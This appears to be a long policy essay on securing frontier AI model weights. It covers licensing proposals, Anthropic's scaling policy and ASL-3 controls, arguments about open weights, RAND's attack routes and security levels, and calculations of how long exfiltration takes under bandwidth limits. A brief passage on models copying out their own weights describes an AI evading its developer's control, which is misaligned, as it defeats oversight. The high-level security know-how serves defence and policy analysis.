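Four days before Amodei's testimony, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had promised the White House that they would treat the unreleased weights of their most powerful future models as core intellectual property. They would limit access to employees whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Eight more companies joined them in September.

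Because the promise covered unreleased weights, it applied in the period before release, which a deployment licence misses, and left developers free to publish. Meta had openly released Llama 2 three days before the announcement but could sign without contradiction, because the companies promised only to prevent releases they hadn't intended. They accepted no inspection of their security and no set penalty for breaking their promises, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

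On 30 October Biden went further with Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under the Defense Production Act, Biden directed officials to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", roughly the frontier models of the licensing proposals. A company training such a model, or planning to, had to describe the physical and digital protections around the training. It also had to say who owned and held the weights and how it protected them. Until officials chose another definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned. This interim threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

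Biden's executive order was the only measure of 2023 that put a legal duty concerning weight security on American frontier developers in general. It required them to report how they protected their weights but did not set any particular level of security, so a company could comply by truthfully describing poor protection. The reports would have shown officials which companies had weak defences, and informal pressure from the government can persuade a company to improve. But the order gave no official the power to stop a training run because the weights were at risk.

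The British government took a softer approach before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. It asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and at the end of October it issued its own paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which set out optional practices in nine areas. One area was "security controls including securing model weights". The government advised companies to protect the systems and suppliers around a model as well as the model itself, and warned that thieves might take a model before its developer had added safeguards.

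The companies' replies show how little information such a request could obtain. Anthropic wrote four sentences in *Security controls including securing model weights* and referred readers to its July post. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) covers all nine areas using NIST's general framework for managing AI risks.

The table lists these measures. The last column shows which licence proposals did not list weight security among their conditions.

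| Source | What it would protect | Against whom | From what stage | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Models above a certain size and capability | Competitors and people who would misuse them | Before deployment | Licence condition |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier models | Thieves, including well-resourced adversaries | Development | Possible licence condition |
| Microsoft, May | Highly capable models in data centres | Malicious attackers and adversaries | Training | Licence condition for the data-centre operator |
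| Altman | OpenAI's own weights | Outsiders and insiders | Already in place | Company practice; not among the licensing steps he listed |
| Fist and colleagues | Frontier models and the data centres that train them | Hackers, thieves and internal leakers | Development | Rule for data centres and condition of government contracts; not among their examples of licence conditions |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Advanced models | Adversary nations and gross abusers of human rights | Transfer abroad | Export control; not a listed licence condition |
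| Amodei | Trained models on company servers | Bad actors and foreign adversaries | Storage, even if never deployed | Legal standard |
| Anthropic, July | Models, weights and the research behind them | Insiders and highly resourced attackers | Development | Voluntary, then a condition of government contracts, perhaps later law |
| White House commitments | Unreleased weights | Outsiders and insiders | Before release | Promise |
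| Executive Order 14110 | The training process and the weights | Sophisticated attackers | Planned or current training | Duty to report |
| UK paper | Models and the systems around them | Thieves and other attackers | Development | Advice |

Most of these measures would have applied before deployment, so the idea that a model can be stolen that early had clearly spread, but there was no agreement on how to enforce protection. The adversaries in the table range from a careless employee to a hostile state, and a defence that stops the employee may be useless against the state. Policymakers had no common scale for such differences until 2024, when RAND introduced its five security levels.

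### Training only what a developer can guard

Some of the same people considered a stricter rule. Perhaps a developer should not create or keep a model whose weights would be dangerous if stolen, unless it can prevent the theft. This rule follows fairly directly from the case for a development licence. A duty to take reasonable precautions is weaker, because it lets a company go ahead once it has done its best, even when its best is plainly inadequate.

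Anderljung and colleagues included a version of this among the practices they expected future frontier models to need. A developer could start training only after reaching "certain safety and security milestones". For example, it might have to show that two-party control was working before it began the main training run. Experiments on smaller versions of the model would help it predict what the full version could do.

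Their advice to consider deleting the most dangerous models extends the stricter rule to models that already exist. For a model with no known severe risk but a lot of uncertainty, they suggested limiting transfers of the weights to high-risk parties during a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months. Deletion leaves nothing to steal, but it is hard to ask of a company that has just paid for the training. The company would still have its data and methods, and could train the model again once its security improved.

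Anthropic made the stricter rule company policy in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of possessing one, such as someone stealing it and using it to make weapons of mass destruction. Each level therefore specified the protections Anthropic needed to store a model safely, whether or not it deployed the model. For ASL-3, the level above Anthropic's models at the time, security had to make theft unlikely for anyone other than a state, and expensive even for a state.

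Under the policy, Anthropic undertook to test its models at least every time the effective compute used in training grew fourfold. If its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to protect them, it would pause training until the protections caught up. No licence or law required this, but the commitment was in substance the security milestone that Anderljung and colleagues had described.

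The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies catastrophic risks from AI, thought policies of this kind involved too much guesswork. In *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a letter to a US government agency that was collecting views on open weights, MIRI pointed out that both Anthropic's policy and a similar one from OpenAI depend on predicting what a model will be able to do, so that the company has the right security ready. In its view, nobody had a principled way to make such predictions, so a training run could "overshoot" the developer's security.

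Suppose a company expects its next model to need only ASL-2 protection but discovers after training that it needs ASL-3, which will take six months to install. For those six months, the company holds the weights of a dangerous model behind defences it considers too weak. Testing during training shortens this period but may not remove it. MIRI doubted that existing tests brought out everything a model could do, or that they covered every way it might cause harm. It also warned that later techniques might make published weights more capable. This warning applies equally to stolen weights, because a thief can keep a file that seems harmless and try new techniques on it later.

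Another of MIRI's reasons for strictness was Altman's worry about models that copy themselves out. A developer would then have to prevent the model from copying out its own weights as well as prevent intruders from stealing them, and two-party control among its staff addresses only part of that problem. MIRI did mention early-stage research on models that run only on particular chips, so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. This research might make the choice between guarding a model and not training it less stark.

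MIRI concluded that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on a public that has not agreed to them. It believed that the AI systems of early 2024 probably didn't pose such risks, and it saw good reasons for researchers to have open access to models of that kind. For future systems, it demanded that developers understand a powerful model's likely abilities before training it, well enough to have adequate security in place. If predictions of those abilities are as poor as MIRI thought, this demand comes close to a ban on training such models until the science improves. Read less strictly, it requires developers to prepare for the worst plausible result, which would be expensive but possible.

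The main reply is that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will just take the lead. Amodei made a national version of this argument to the Senate when explaining why his company built a technology he considered so dangerous. If the United States gave it up, he said, that would "simply hand over its power, risks, and moral dilemmas to adversaries". Similarly, if Anthropic paused for a year to improve its security, its competitors would probably carry on, and the most capable model in the world might then be stored on less secure servers.

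This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against a rule that binds every domestic developer, because a company that obeys such a rule does not fall behind its domestic rivals. Amodei accepted that strict testing standards might slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He thought good security would help offset the delay, because keeping chips and models out of its rivals' hands would preserve a large enough lead for the United States to impose rigorous standards on its own companies.

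The reply also depends on whether the leader can protect its lead. If a rival can steal the best model, a company that keeps training to stay ahead partly benefits the rival, which gets the model without paying to develop it. Someone who fears a hostile state's progress in AI therefore has more reason than most to insist that a company secure its weights before it trains. The case for continuing is stronger if the rival could soon build a similar model itself, because a pause would then give up the lead and prevent little.

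In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The original policy had already allowed the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the new version, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

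Altman had moved in a similar direction. He had proposed a licensing agency, but by May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Neither change shows that the stricter rule was wrong, but both support Anderljung and colleagues' prediction that voluntary measures would be useful but insufficient. Anthropic's pledge lasted less than two and a half years, and the company could withdraw it without anyone's permission.

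## The case against restricting release or licensing developers

Many critics of the 2023 proposals agreed that someone would probably steal a frontier model. Some thought theft made it futile to withhold weights from the public. Others thought licensing would do more harm than the models it covered would. A third group wanted much better security but didn't think it required licensing.

### If spies can take the weights anyway

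Jeremy Howard made an early version of the futility argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which called the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective". Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had begun the essay as a critical review of the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He reasoned that if the law confined the most powerful models to a few companies, everyone who wanted wealth or power would need a full copy. The weights were "just a bunch of numbers" that people could pass around for free. A rich company could spend about $100 million training its own model, and others could get someone else's through blackmail, bribery or theft.

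The 2024 versions were mostly about China. In March the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on X with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Andreessen replied that if AI was like the atomic bomb, one would expect laboratories with armed guards, but he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". In the post, which Fortune (2024) quoted at length, he suggested that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He said he assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night, but gave no evidence. He also called for the government to nationalise OpenAI, but Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, explains that Andreessen did not mean it and wanted to show the folly of closed development.

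Mark Zuckerberg gave the fullest version of this argument in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that models that fit on a thumb drive were fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies were far from being able to prevent it. If American developers kept their models closed, he expected a few big companies and hostile governments to have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

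Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Capable states can steal the weights of American frontier models, whatever the developers do.
2. Withholding the weights from the public therefore does not keep them from those states.
3. Withholding does keep them from allies, researchers and small firms, who lose the benefits.
4. The state thief is the actor who matters. Whatever harm other people could do with the weights is too small to justify the loss.
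5. So developers should not withhold weights, and governments should not make them.

The argument depends on the fourth premise. Someone can accept the first three and still want developers to withhold a dangerous model, because withholding it keeps it from everyone who can't steal the weights or get a copy from the thief. One danger Anderljung and colleagues considered was a model that would let a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. A major state already employs experts, so it would gain less from such a model than a terrorist group would. The premise is more plausible for abilities that mainly help governments, such as military planning.

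Howard expected hackers to distribute stolen weights on hidden websites, where organised criminals and many others would copy them, so he didn't need this premise. His version of the argument instead assumes that stolen weights usually circulate, but an intelligence service that steals a model to gain an advantage has an obvious reason to keep it private.

The first premise also assumes more than it seems to. Andreessen described laboratories that were careless in 2024, and careless companies can improve. A few months later, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complained about the same weaknesses in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought laboratories measured their security against that of ordinary start-ups, and that all of America's investment in AI would be wasted if China could steal the weights. Unlike Andreessen, he concluded that laboratories should lock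 the weights down. Andreessen's conclusion follows from the same facts only if no affordable level of security would stop a determined state, or even slow it much. Slowing it would matter because a state that steals one model still has to steal the next, whereas it can simply download every model a developer publishes.

Andreessen gave another reason for openness in a 2024 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*. He said that software companies once hid their code so that attackers could not find its flaws, but the flaws remained, and anyone who obtained the code could find them all. In his account, security experts came to prefer publishing code, so that more people look for mistakes, and designing it to be safe even when attackers can read it.

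Opening code to outside inspection is good advice for finding flaws in software, but it transfers poorly to a model that is dangerous in itself. An attacker who reads a web server's code still has to break into the server, while one who takes a model that can design weapons already has what he wants, and outside inspection doesn't make the file harmless to other people. Even with ordinary software, experts withhold news of a flaw until the company has had time to fix it. Anderljung and colleagues base their approach to frontier AI on this practice, and would hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until someone can show that releasing them is safe.

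Zuckerberg has since qualified his position. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). This caution makes sense only if keeping a model closed would keep it from somebody dangerous. If theft made restriction futile, that would apply to superintelligence too, and probably more strongly, because more states would try to steal it.

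### Unenforceable rules and concentrated power

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), a month before the paper by Anderljung and colleagues appeared. Their case did not depend on theft, because they expected malicious developers to ignore the licence and train models themselves. They argued that a government would therefore have to watch the data centres, and that as training became cheaper it would have to watch more of them, in every country.

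Their main evidence was the falling cost of training. Between 2012 and 2019, they note, it became 44 times cheaper to train an image classifier of a given quality. If language models followed the same path, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had cost less than $1 million. Its developer used 384 A100 chips for 60 days, which comes to

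384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours.

At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, this would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. They therefore assume a price near the bottom of the range, which is reasonable for a bulk buyer. They conclude that licensing would gain "a few years" at most.

A delay of a few years might be worthwhile, especially if people used it to strengthen their defences. A duty to guard weights would also be easier to enforce than a ban on unlicensed training, because the models most worth stealing belong to a few large, well-known companies, which a regulator can find without watching every data centre. Criminals training their own models without a licence are a real problem, but that doesn't justify letting OpenAI or Google leave their weights unprotected.

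Kapoor and Narayanan's other objection was that licensing would leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications already ran on GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found one weakness in it could exploit them all. If many employers screened applicants with the same model, they might all reject the same person. The few companies that supplied everyone's chatbots would also influence which opinions people considered acceptable. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

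Howard took the argument about power furthest. He argued that licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI turns out to be only moderately important. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the case licensing is meant for, people with full access to a model would have an enormous advantage over those who can use only a restricted service. Licensing would then give that advantage to a few companies, and the board that decides who may join them would become perhaps the most powerful body in the world. He thought it safer to let most people, who mean no harm, use the best models to protect themselves.

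The objections that licensing is unenforceable and that it threatens competition can both be true if honest firms obey and criminals and foreign governments do not. A small company would then lose its chance to compete while the law's targets carried on. But the two objections are in tension, because the more people evade the rule, the less it can concentrate power.

Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation "can increase the power of incumbents" even when the regulator has enough expertise, and they write that its designers should actively combat this. To prevent capture, they suggest giving many interest groups a say in the rules, relying on independent experts and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they have regulated. They also propose subsidies for smaller developers. These measures might keep a regulator honest, but they would not remove the advantage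 that worried Howard. OpenAI was already withholding its best weights without any licensing law, but a licence could hinder competitors who would have published theirs. Strict security conditions would hinder them further, because defending weights against a foreign intelligence service probably costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large company.

Howard preferred to regulate how people use models. He would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, require safety checks for some of those connections, and hold users liable for the harm they do. He argued that training a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that criminals and governments will steal models. If he is right about theft, a developer that trains a dangerous model and guards it poorly has created a risk before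 any customer uses it, and liability claims won't reach the thieves.

Later legal scholarship has mostly raised narrower doubts. Daniel Carpenter (2024) and a co-author found that the comparison with licensing new drugs fits badly in several places. A regulator would struggle to define the product it was approving, nobody knows enough about the possible harms to put probabilities on them, and the risks may spread from one user to others. Daniel Ho (2024) and his co-authors warned against adopting licensing, disclosure, registration or auditing rules before checking that they were technically and institutionally feasible. A Brookings article called licensing alone insufficient, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale. Licensing might also face lawsuits in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms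 or outputs some protection, though not enough to rule out regulation.

### When a leak adds risk

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told VentureBeat that the senators' letter to Meta about LLaMA was a "nasty gram" that could intimidate companies without any new law. He feared that lawmakers would next pressure the websites that host open models. Others doubted that the leak had done much harm. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models, had worked on anti-spam systems and said spammers had much cheaper tools than LLaMA. Christopher Manning, who directed the Stanford AI Lab, noted that LLaMA was less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than existing open ones. A government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published Falcon, which he considered better, so he thought LLaMA's release had made little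 difference to how widely language models spread.

Prakash and Manning were reasoning about marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights get out − expected harm if they do not.

Under the argument against restriction, a leak is harmful only if the model adds to the risk from existing tools, however badly the leaker behaved and however many people downloaded the file. Suppose fraudsters cheat 1,000 people a month with existing tools, and 1,010 a month after a leak. The leak is responsible for ten more victims a month. Counting every fraud committed with the leaked model might give several hundred, because some fraudsters would have switched to it from other tools. 4chan users stripped LLaMA of its safeguards, which shows that they wanted such a model, but judging the harm would also require knowing what they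 could do without it.

In 2024 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first names a specific threat, then asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add to the threat, asks how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and his colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models, which equally undermines confident claims of danger and of safety.

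Supporters of licensing agree that what matters is the risk a model adds. Anderljung and colleagues write that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The two sides disagree about what to do while the added risk is unknown. The critics want evidence of added harm before the government restricts anything, whereas Anderljung and colleagues want evidence of safety before a developer gives up control of a model.

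Marginal risk also depends on what the public already has. If a company already sells access to a model through an API, a leak of the weights adds only what the company's safeguards would have blocked. If someone steals a model that has not been deployed, the thief gains everything that model can do beyond the best one on the market. Marginal risk therefore helps the critics by making the LLaMA leak look fairly minor, but it also supports strict protection for an unreleased model that is well ahead of the rest.

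The US government adopted this way of thinking in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency MIRI had written to, reported on open weights under President Biden's executive order. Its "marginal risk analysis" considered the specific risks of open weights rather than the general risks of AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA compared restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". Its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), limits this advice to currently available systems, and the report leaves open the possibility of restrictions if future models prove more dangerous.

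The weak point in this plan is that, as NTIA admitted, the United States did not then have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Even a well-equipped agency might find evidence of danger only after a developer had published the weights, when nobody could recall them. NTIA's conclusion is also narrower than critics of licensing might like, because it concerns only weights that a developer chooses to publish. A government can allow that while requiring other developers to protect the weights they keep.

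### Security without a licence

Many people who disagree about open release can agree that developers should guard weights until they decide to release them. A company that sells access to a model loses its main trade secret if a rival steals the weights, and a government that sees AI as a source of national power does not want its adversaries to have them. Neither reason depends on licensing or on thinking that open models are dangerous. Aschenbrenner's case for guarding weights rests on national security. Meta promised the White House that it would protect its unreleased weights in the same week that it published Llama 2.

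The difficulty is that a company's own losses may be much smaller than everyone else's. Imagine that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and cost other people $10 billion. A security programme that costs $500 million would reduce the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. For the developer, the expected saving is

0.15 × $1 billion = $150 million,

so the programme isn't worth buying. Counting everyone's losses, the saving is

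0.15 × $11 billion = $1.65 billion,

more than three times the cost. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this kind would exist wherever a stolen model could seriously harm outsiders. Self-interest would then produce some security, and too little.

This shows that the law may have to require more, but not that it must do so through a licence. A government could set a standard and fine companies that fall short, or refuse to buy from them. The advantage of a licence is that the regulator can check the defences before training begins.

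Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a legal duty for frontier developers to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly, and share the details with a government agency on request. The government could block the deployment of a dangerous model, but the published summary includes no requirement for permission to train one. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The financial thresholds answer part of Howard's complaint, because a small company could train a large model without being covered. They also leave a gap, because that company would have no duty under these rules to protect its model from theft.

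### Open weights in 2026

By July 2026 the debate had turned to Chinese models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built it partly by training on the outputs of American models without permission, and companies began to fear a US ban on open weights. Such a ban would be difficult because people still dispute what counts as open source and a government would struggle to police downloads.

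Dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* lists OpenAI and the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. OpenAI and Microsoft had both called for licensing in 2023. The two positions are compatible, because a government can license the most dangerous models and leave the rest open, but the companies' emphasis had clearly changed.

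Anthropic did not sign the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, was among those who accused it of lobbying to hinder Chinese competitors. Amodei replied in a blog post that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He said he had refused to sign because he disagreed with the letter's claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He thinks they make it harder to apply safeguards and monitor use, which raises the risk of cyber and biological attacks. He wanted controls on chip exports, action against Chinese companies that misuse American models, and mandatory safety tests for open and closed models alike.

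The same test could still be harder for open models to pass. If a model can help design a pathogen, its developer might pass by offering it through an API that blocks such requests. A developer that wanted to publish the same weights might fail, because anyone could remove the block. Amodei's proposal therefore would not ban open weights, but it could prevent the open release of the most dangerous models, depending on what the test measured and who set the pass mark. On the marginal-risk view, the test would also have to take Kimi K3 into account, because an American model no more capable than one that anybody can already download adds little risk, whether its developer or a thief publishes it.

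Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August in a 14-page essay, calling for lower barriers to open models in the US so that US companies could compete better with Chinese companies. Reuters reported that Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, on the same day. The model was smaller than the leading ones and could run on a computer with a single graphics card, so its release did not show how Meta would treat weights it considered dangerous.

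## How hard frontier weights are to steal

Supporters and opponents of licensing both assumed that someone could steal a frontier model's weights, but neither side had much direct evidence. Anderljung and colleagues' case for a second licence depended on theft being likely enough to justify one. Zuckerberg and Andreessen's argument against withholding weights assumed that China could steal them so easily that withholding them achieved nothing. The difficulty depends on the thief and on how much the developer has invested in security, so an intelligence service might be able to steal a model that criminals could not.

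### RAND's list of attack routes

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a supporter of licensing, co-wrote an interim report on the problem in 2023. Sella Nevo and five co-authors published the final report in 2024. They interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the rest came from national security agencies and the security industry.

Nevo and his co-authors listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, grouped into nine families. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. They also included a few that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely to work, and a few that several experts said governments had used in secret.

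| Family | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to run commands on the developer's machines |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Gets hold of a real user's login and misuses it |
| Attacks on access control | 4 | Defeats the system that decides who may open a file |
| Ways around the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
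| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or imitates the model from its outputs |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Eavesdrops on systems or gets into isolated ones |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters buildings or tampers with equipment; at the extreme, uses armed force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or plants people |

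Strong defenses against one family of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another. A company with excellent software security could still have its weights stolen by a bribed employee, or from a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

The experts then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of whether a single operation could complete one useful step against an average technology company with only basic protection, not of the chance of stealing a leading model's weights. A well-defended laboratory should be harder to attack, and a full theft may take several steps, but a determined attacker can try many times. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for the most capable attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

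### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of the matching class, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limited permissions, basic staff training |
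| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys under central control, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
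| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The jump from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the 2023 proposals. SL2 roughly means following ordinary good security practice thoroughly, and it doesn't protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The general standards that Fist and his co-authors wanted for frontier developers would help a company towards SL2, but SL3 requires measures designed specifically to protect the weights.

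SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. SL4 is meant to stop standard operations, which RAND describes as ones a leading institution can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations, the handful for which the most capable states build custom tools and assign dedicated teams. China might run either kind against an American laboratory, so "secure against China" could mean SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly China wanted the model.

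RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about the details of SL3, but they disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others found that limit unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are best read as informed judgement, because nobody has built an SL5 laboratory and tested it against a state attack.

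RAND did not say which level any particular model needs. A regulator could use the scale to write a licence condition, but would first have to decide which attackers the public needs protection from.

### Can a developer keep out a top state?

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible." Off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Reaching SL5 would mean redesigning data centres, developing new hardware and probably getting help from national security agencies, and some of this could take years. Even then, RAND said only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which is weaker wording than the "can likely" it used for the other levels.

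This supports the first premise of the futility argument, but only for the strongest attackers and only as of 2024. RAND avoided listing measures that needed new research or might prove infeasible, so it evidently thought an SL5 system could be built. It also said that even the most advanced states carry out top-priority operations infrequently. A laboratory at SL4 might still lose its weights to China, but China would have to make that theft one of its few top priorities and might have to do so again for the next model.

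Much of the difficulty of protecting weights comes from serving customers. A commercial model has to be online around the clock, with copies of its weights on many machines that accept requests from strangers. RAND's plan for SL5 would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. In principle, a developer could therefore guard a model more tightly before deployment than after it. Isolation would slow down researchers, who still need to train and test the model, but strict security would disrupt business least before deployment, which is the period a deployment licence doesn't cover.

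### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale. It had not determined that the model needed this protection, but it could not rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, describes some of more than 100 new security controls. One is an automated form of the two-party control that the company had recommended in 2023. This version also requires employees to log in with a physical key.

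Anthropic's laptops run only approved software. Changes to especially sensitive code need extra review, and Claude helps check the routine ones. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that its policy had anticipated. Outside auditors had examined an early design and suggested improvements. Anthropic still planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", so some people or systems could evidently avoid some of the controls.

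The standard aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covers are:

- politically motivated hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations;
- corporate espionage teams;
- employees with no access to the systems that process the weights;
- state-sponsored programmes that attack broadly, without singling out Anthropic.

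It excludes states that specifically target the company and roughly ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Two-party control should make theft harder for them too, but Anthropic does not promise that its defences will stop them.

Anthropic leaves out the strongest attackers because it expects tests to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. This marginal-risk reasoning works reasonably well for biological weapons, the main danger Anthropic had in mind. It works less well if a state that steals the weights passes them to someone without its expert biologists, or if the worry is that a rival will catch up.

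ASL-3 covers similar outsiders to RAND's SL3 but fewer insiders, because SL3 is also meant to reduce the risk from employees who work with the weights. The account of ASL-3's defences comes from Anthropic itself, and the company said it was not claiming "total assurance" even against the attackers they cover. If the defences worked as intended, a state that targeted Anthropic could still steal the weights without the company having broken its promise.

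### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic singled out one control as relatively unusual and experimental. It had begun to limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. The idea takes advantage of the file's size. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them out in

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

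If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

Security staff are unlikely to spot and stop a theft that takes 13 minutes, but they have a reasonable chance if it takes nine days. The thief can cut nine days to less than five by compressing the file, halving the precision of each number much as early LLaMA users did.

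The limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices the intrusion. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, much longer than the nine days needed to copy the weights. To make the copy take a full year, the company would have to limit outgoing data to about 250 kilobits a second.

Text takes up so little data that the strict limit would not disturb a busy service's customers. A machine that serves 100 people at once and sends each of them 50 word fragments a second, at four bytes per fragment, would send only 160 kilobits a second. But a company with 1,000 such machines would send 160 megabits a second in total, enough to carry the whole file in about 14 hours. A limit on each machine therefore works well against an intruder who controls one machine, but much less well against one who controls them all.

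RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. RAND places hardware-enforced limits at SL4, the level at which a company no longer trusts software alone to stop an intruder. Anthropic called its own controls preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

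### Do cloud staff count as insiders?

Anthropic also runs its models in other companies' data centres. It requires these companies to have equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that this was enough. He pointed out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have one.

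Claude was available in many of these companies' data centre regions, so Habryka inferred that they held many copies of its weights. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a computer is extremely hard to protect from someone with that much access. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not think the choice especially reckless.

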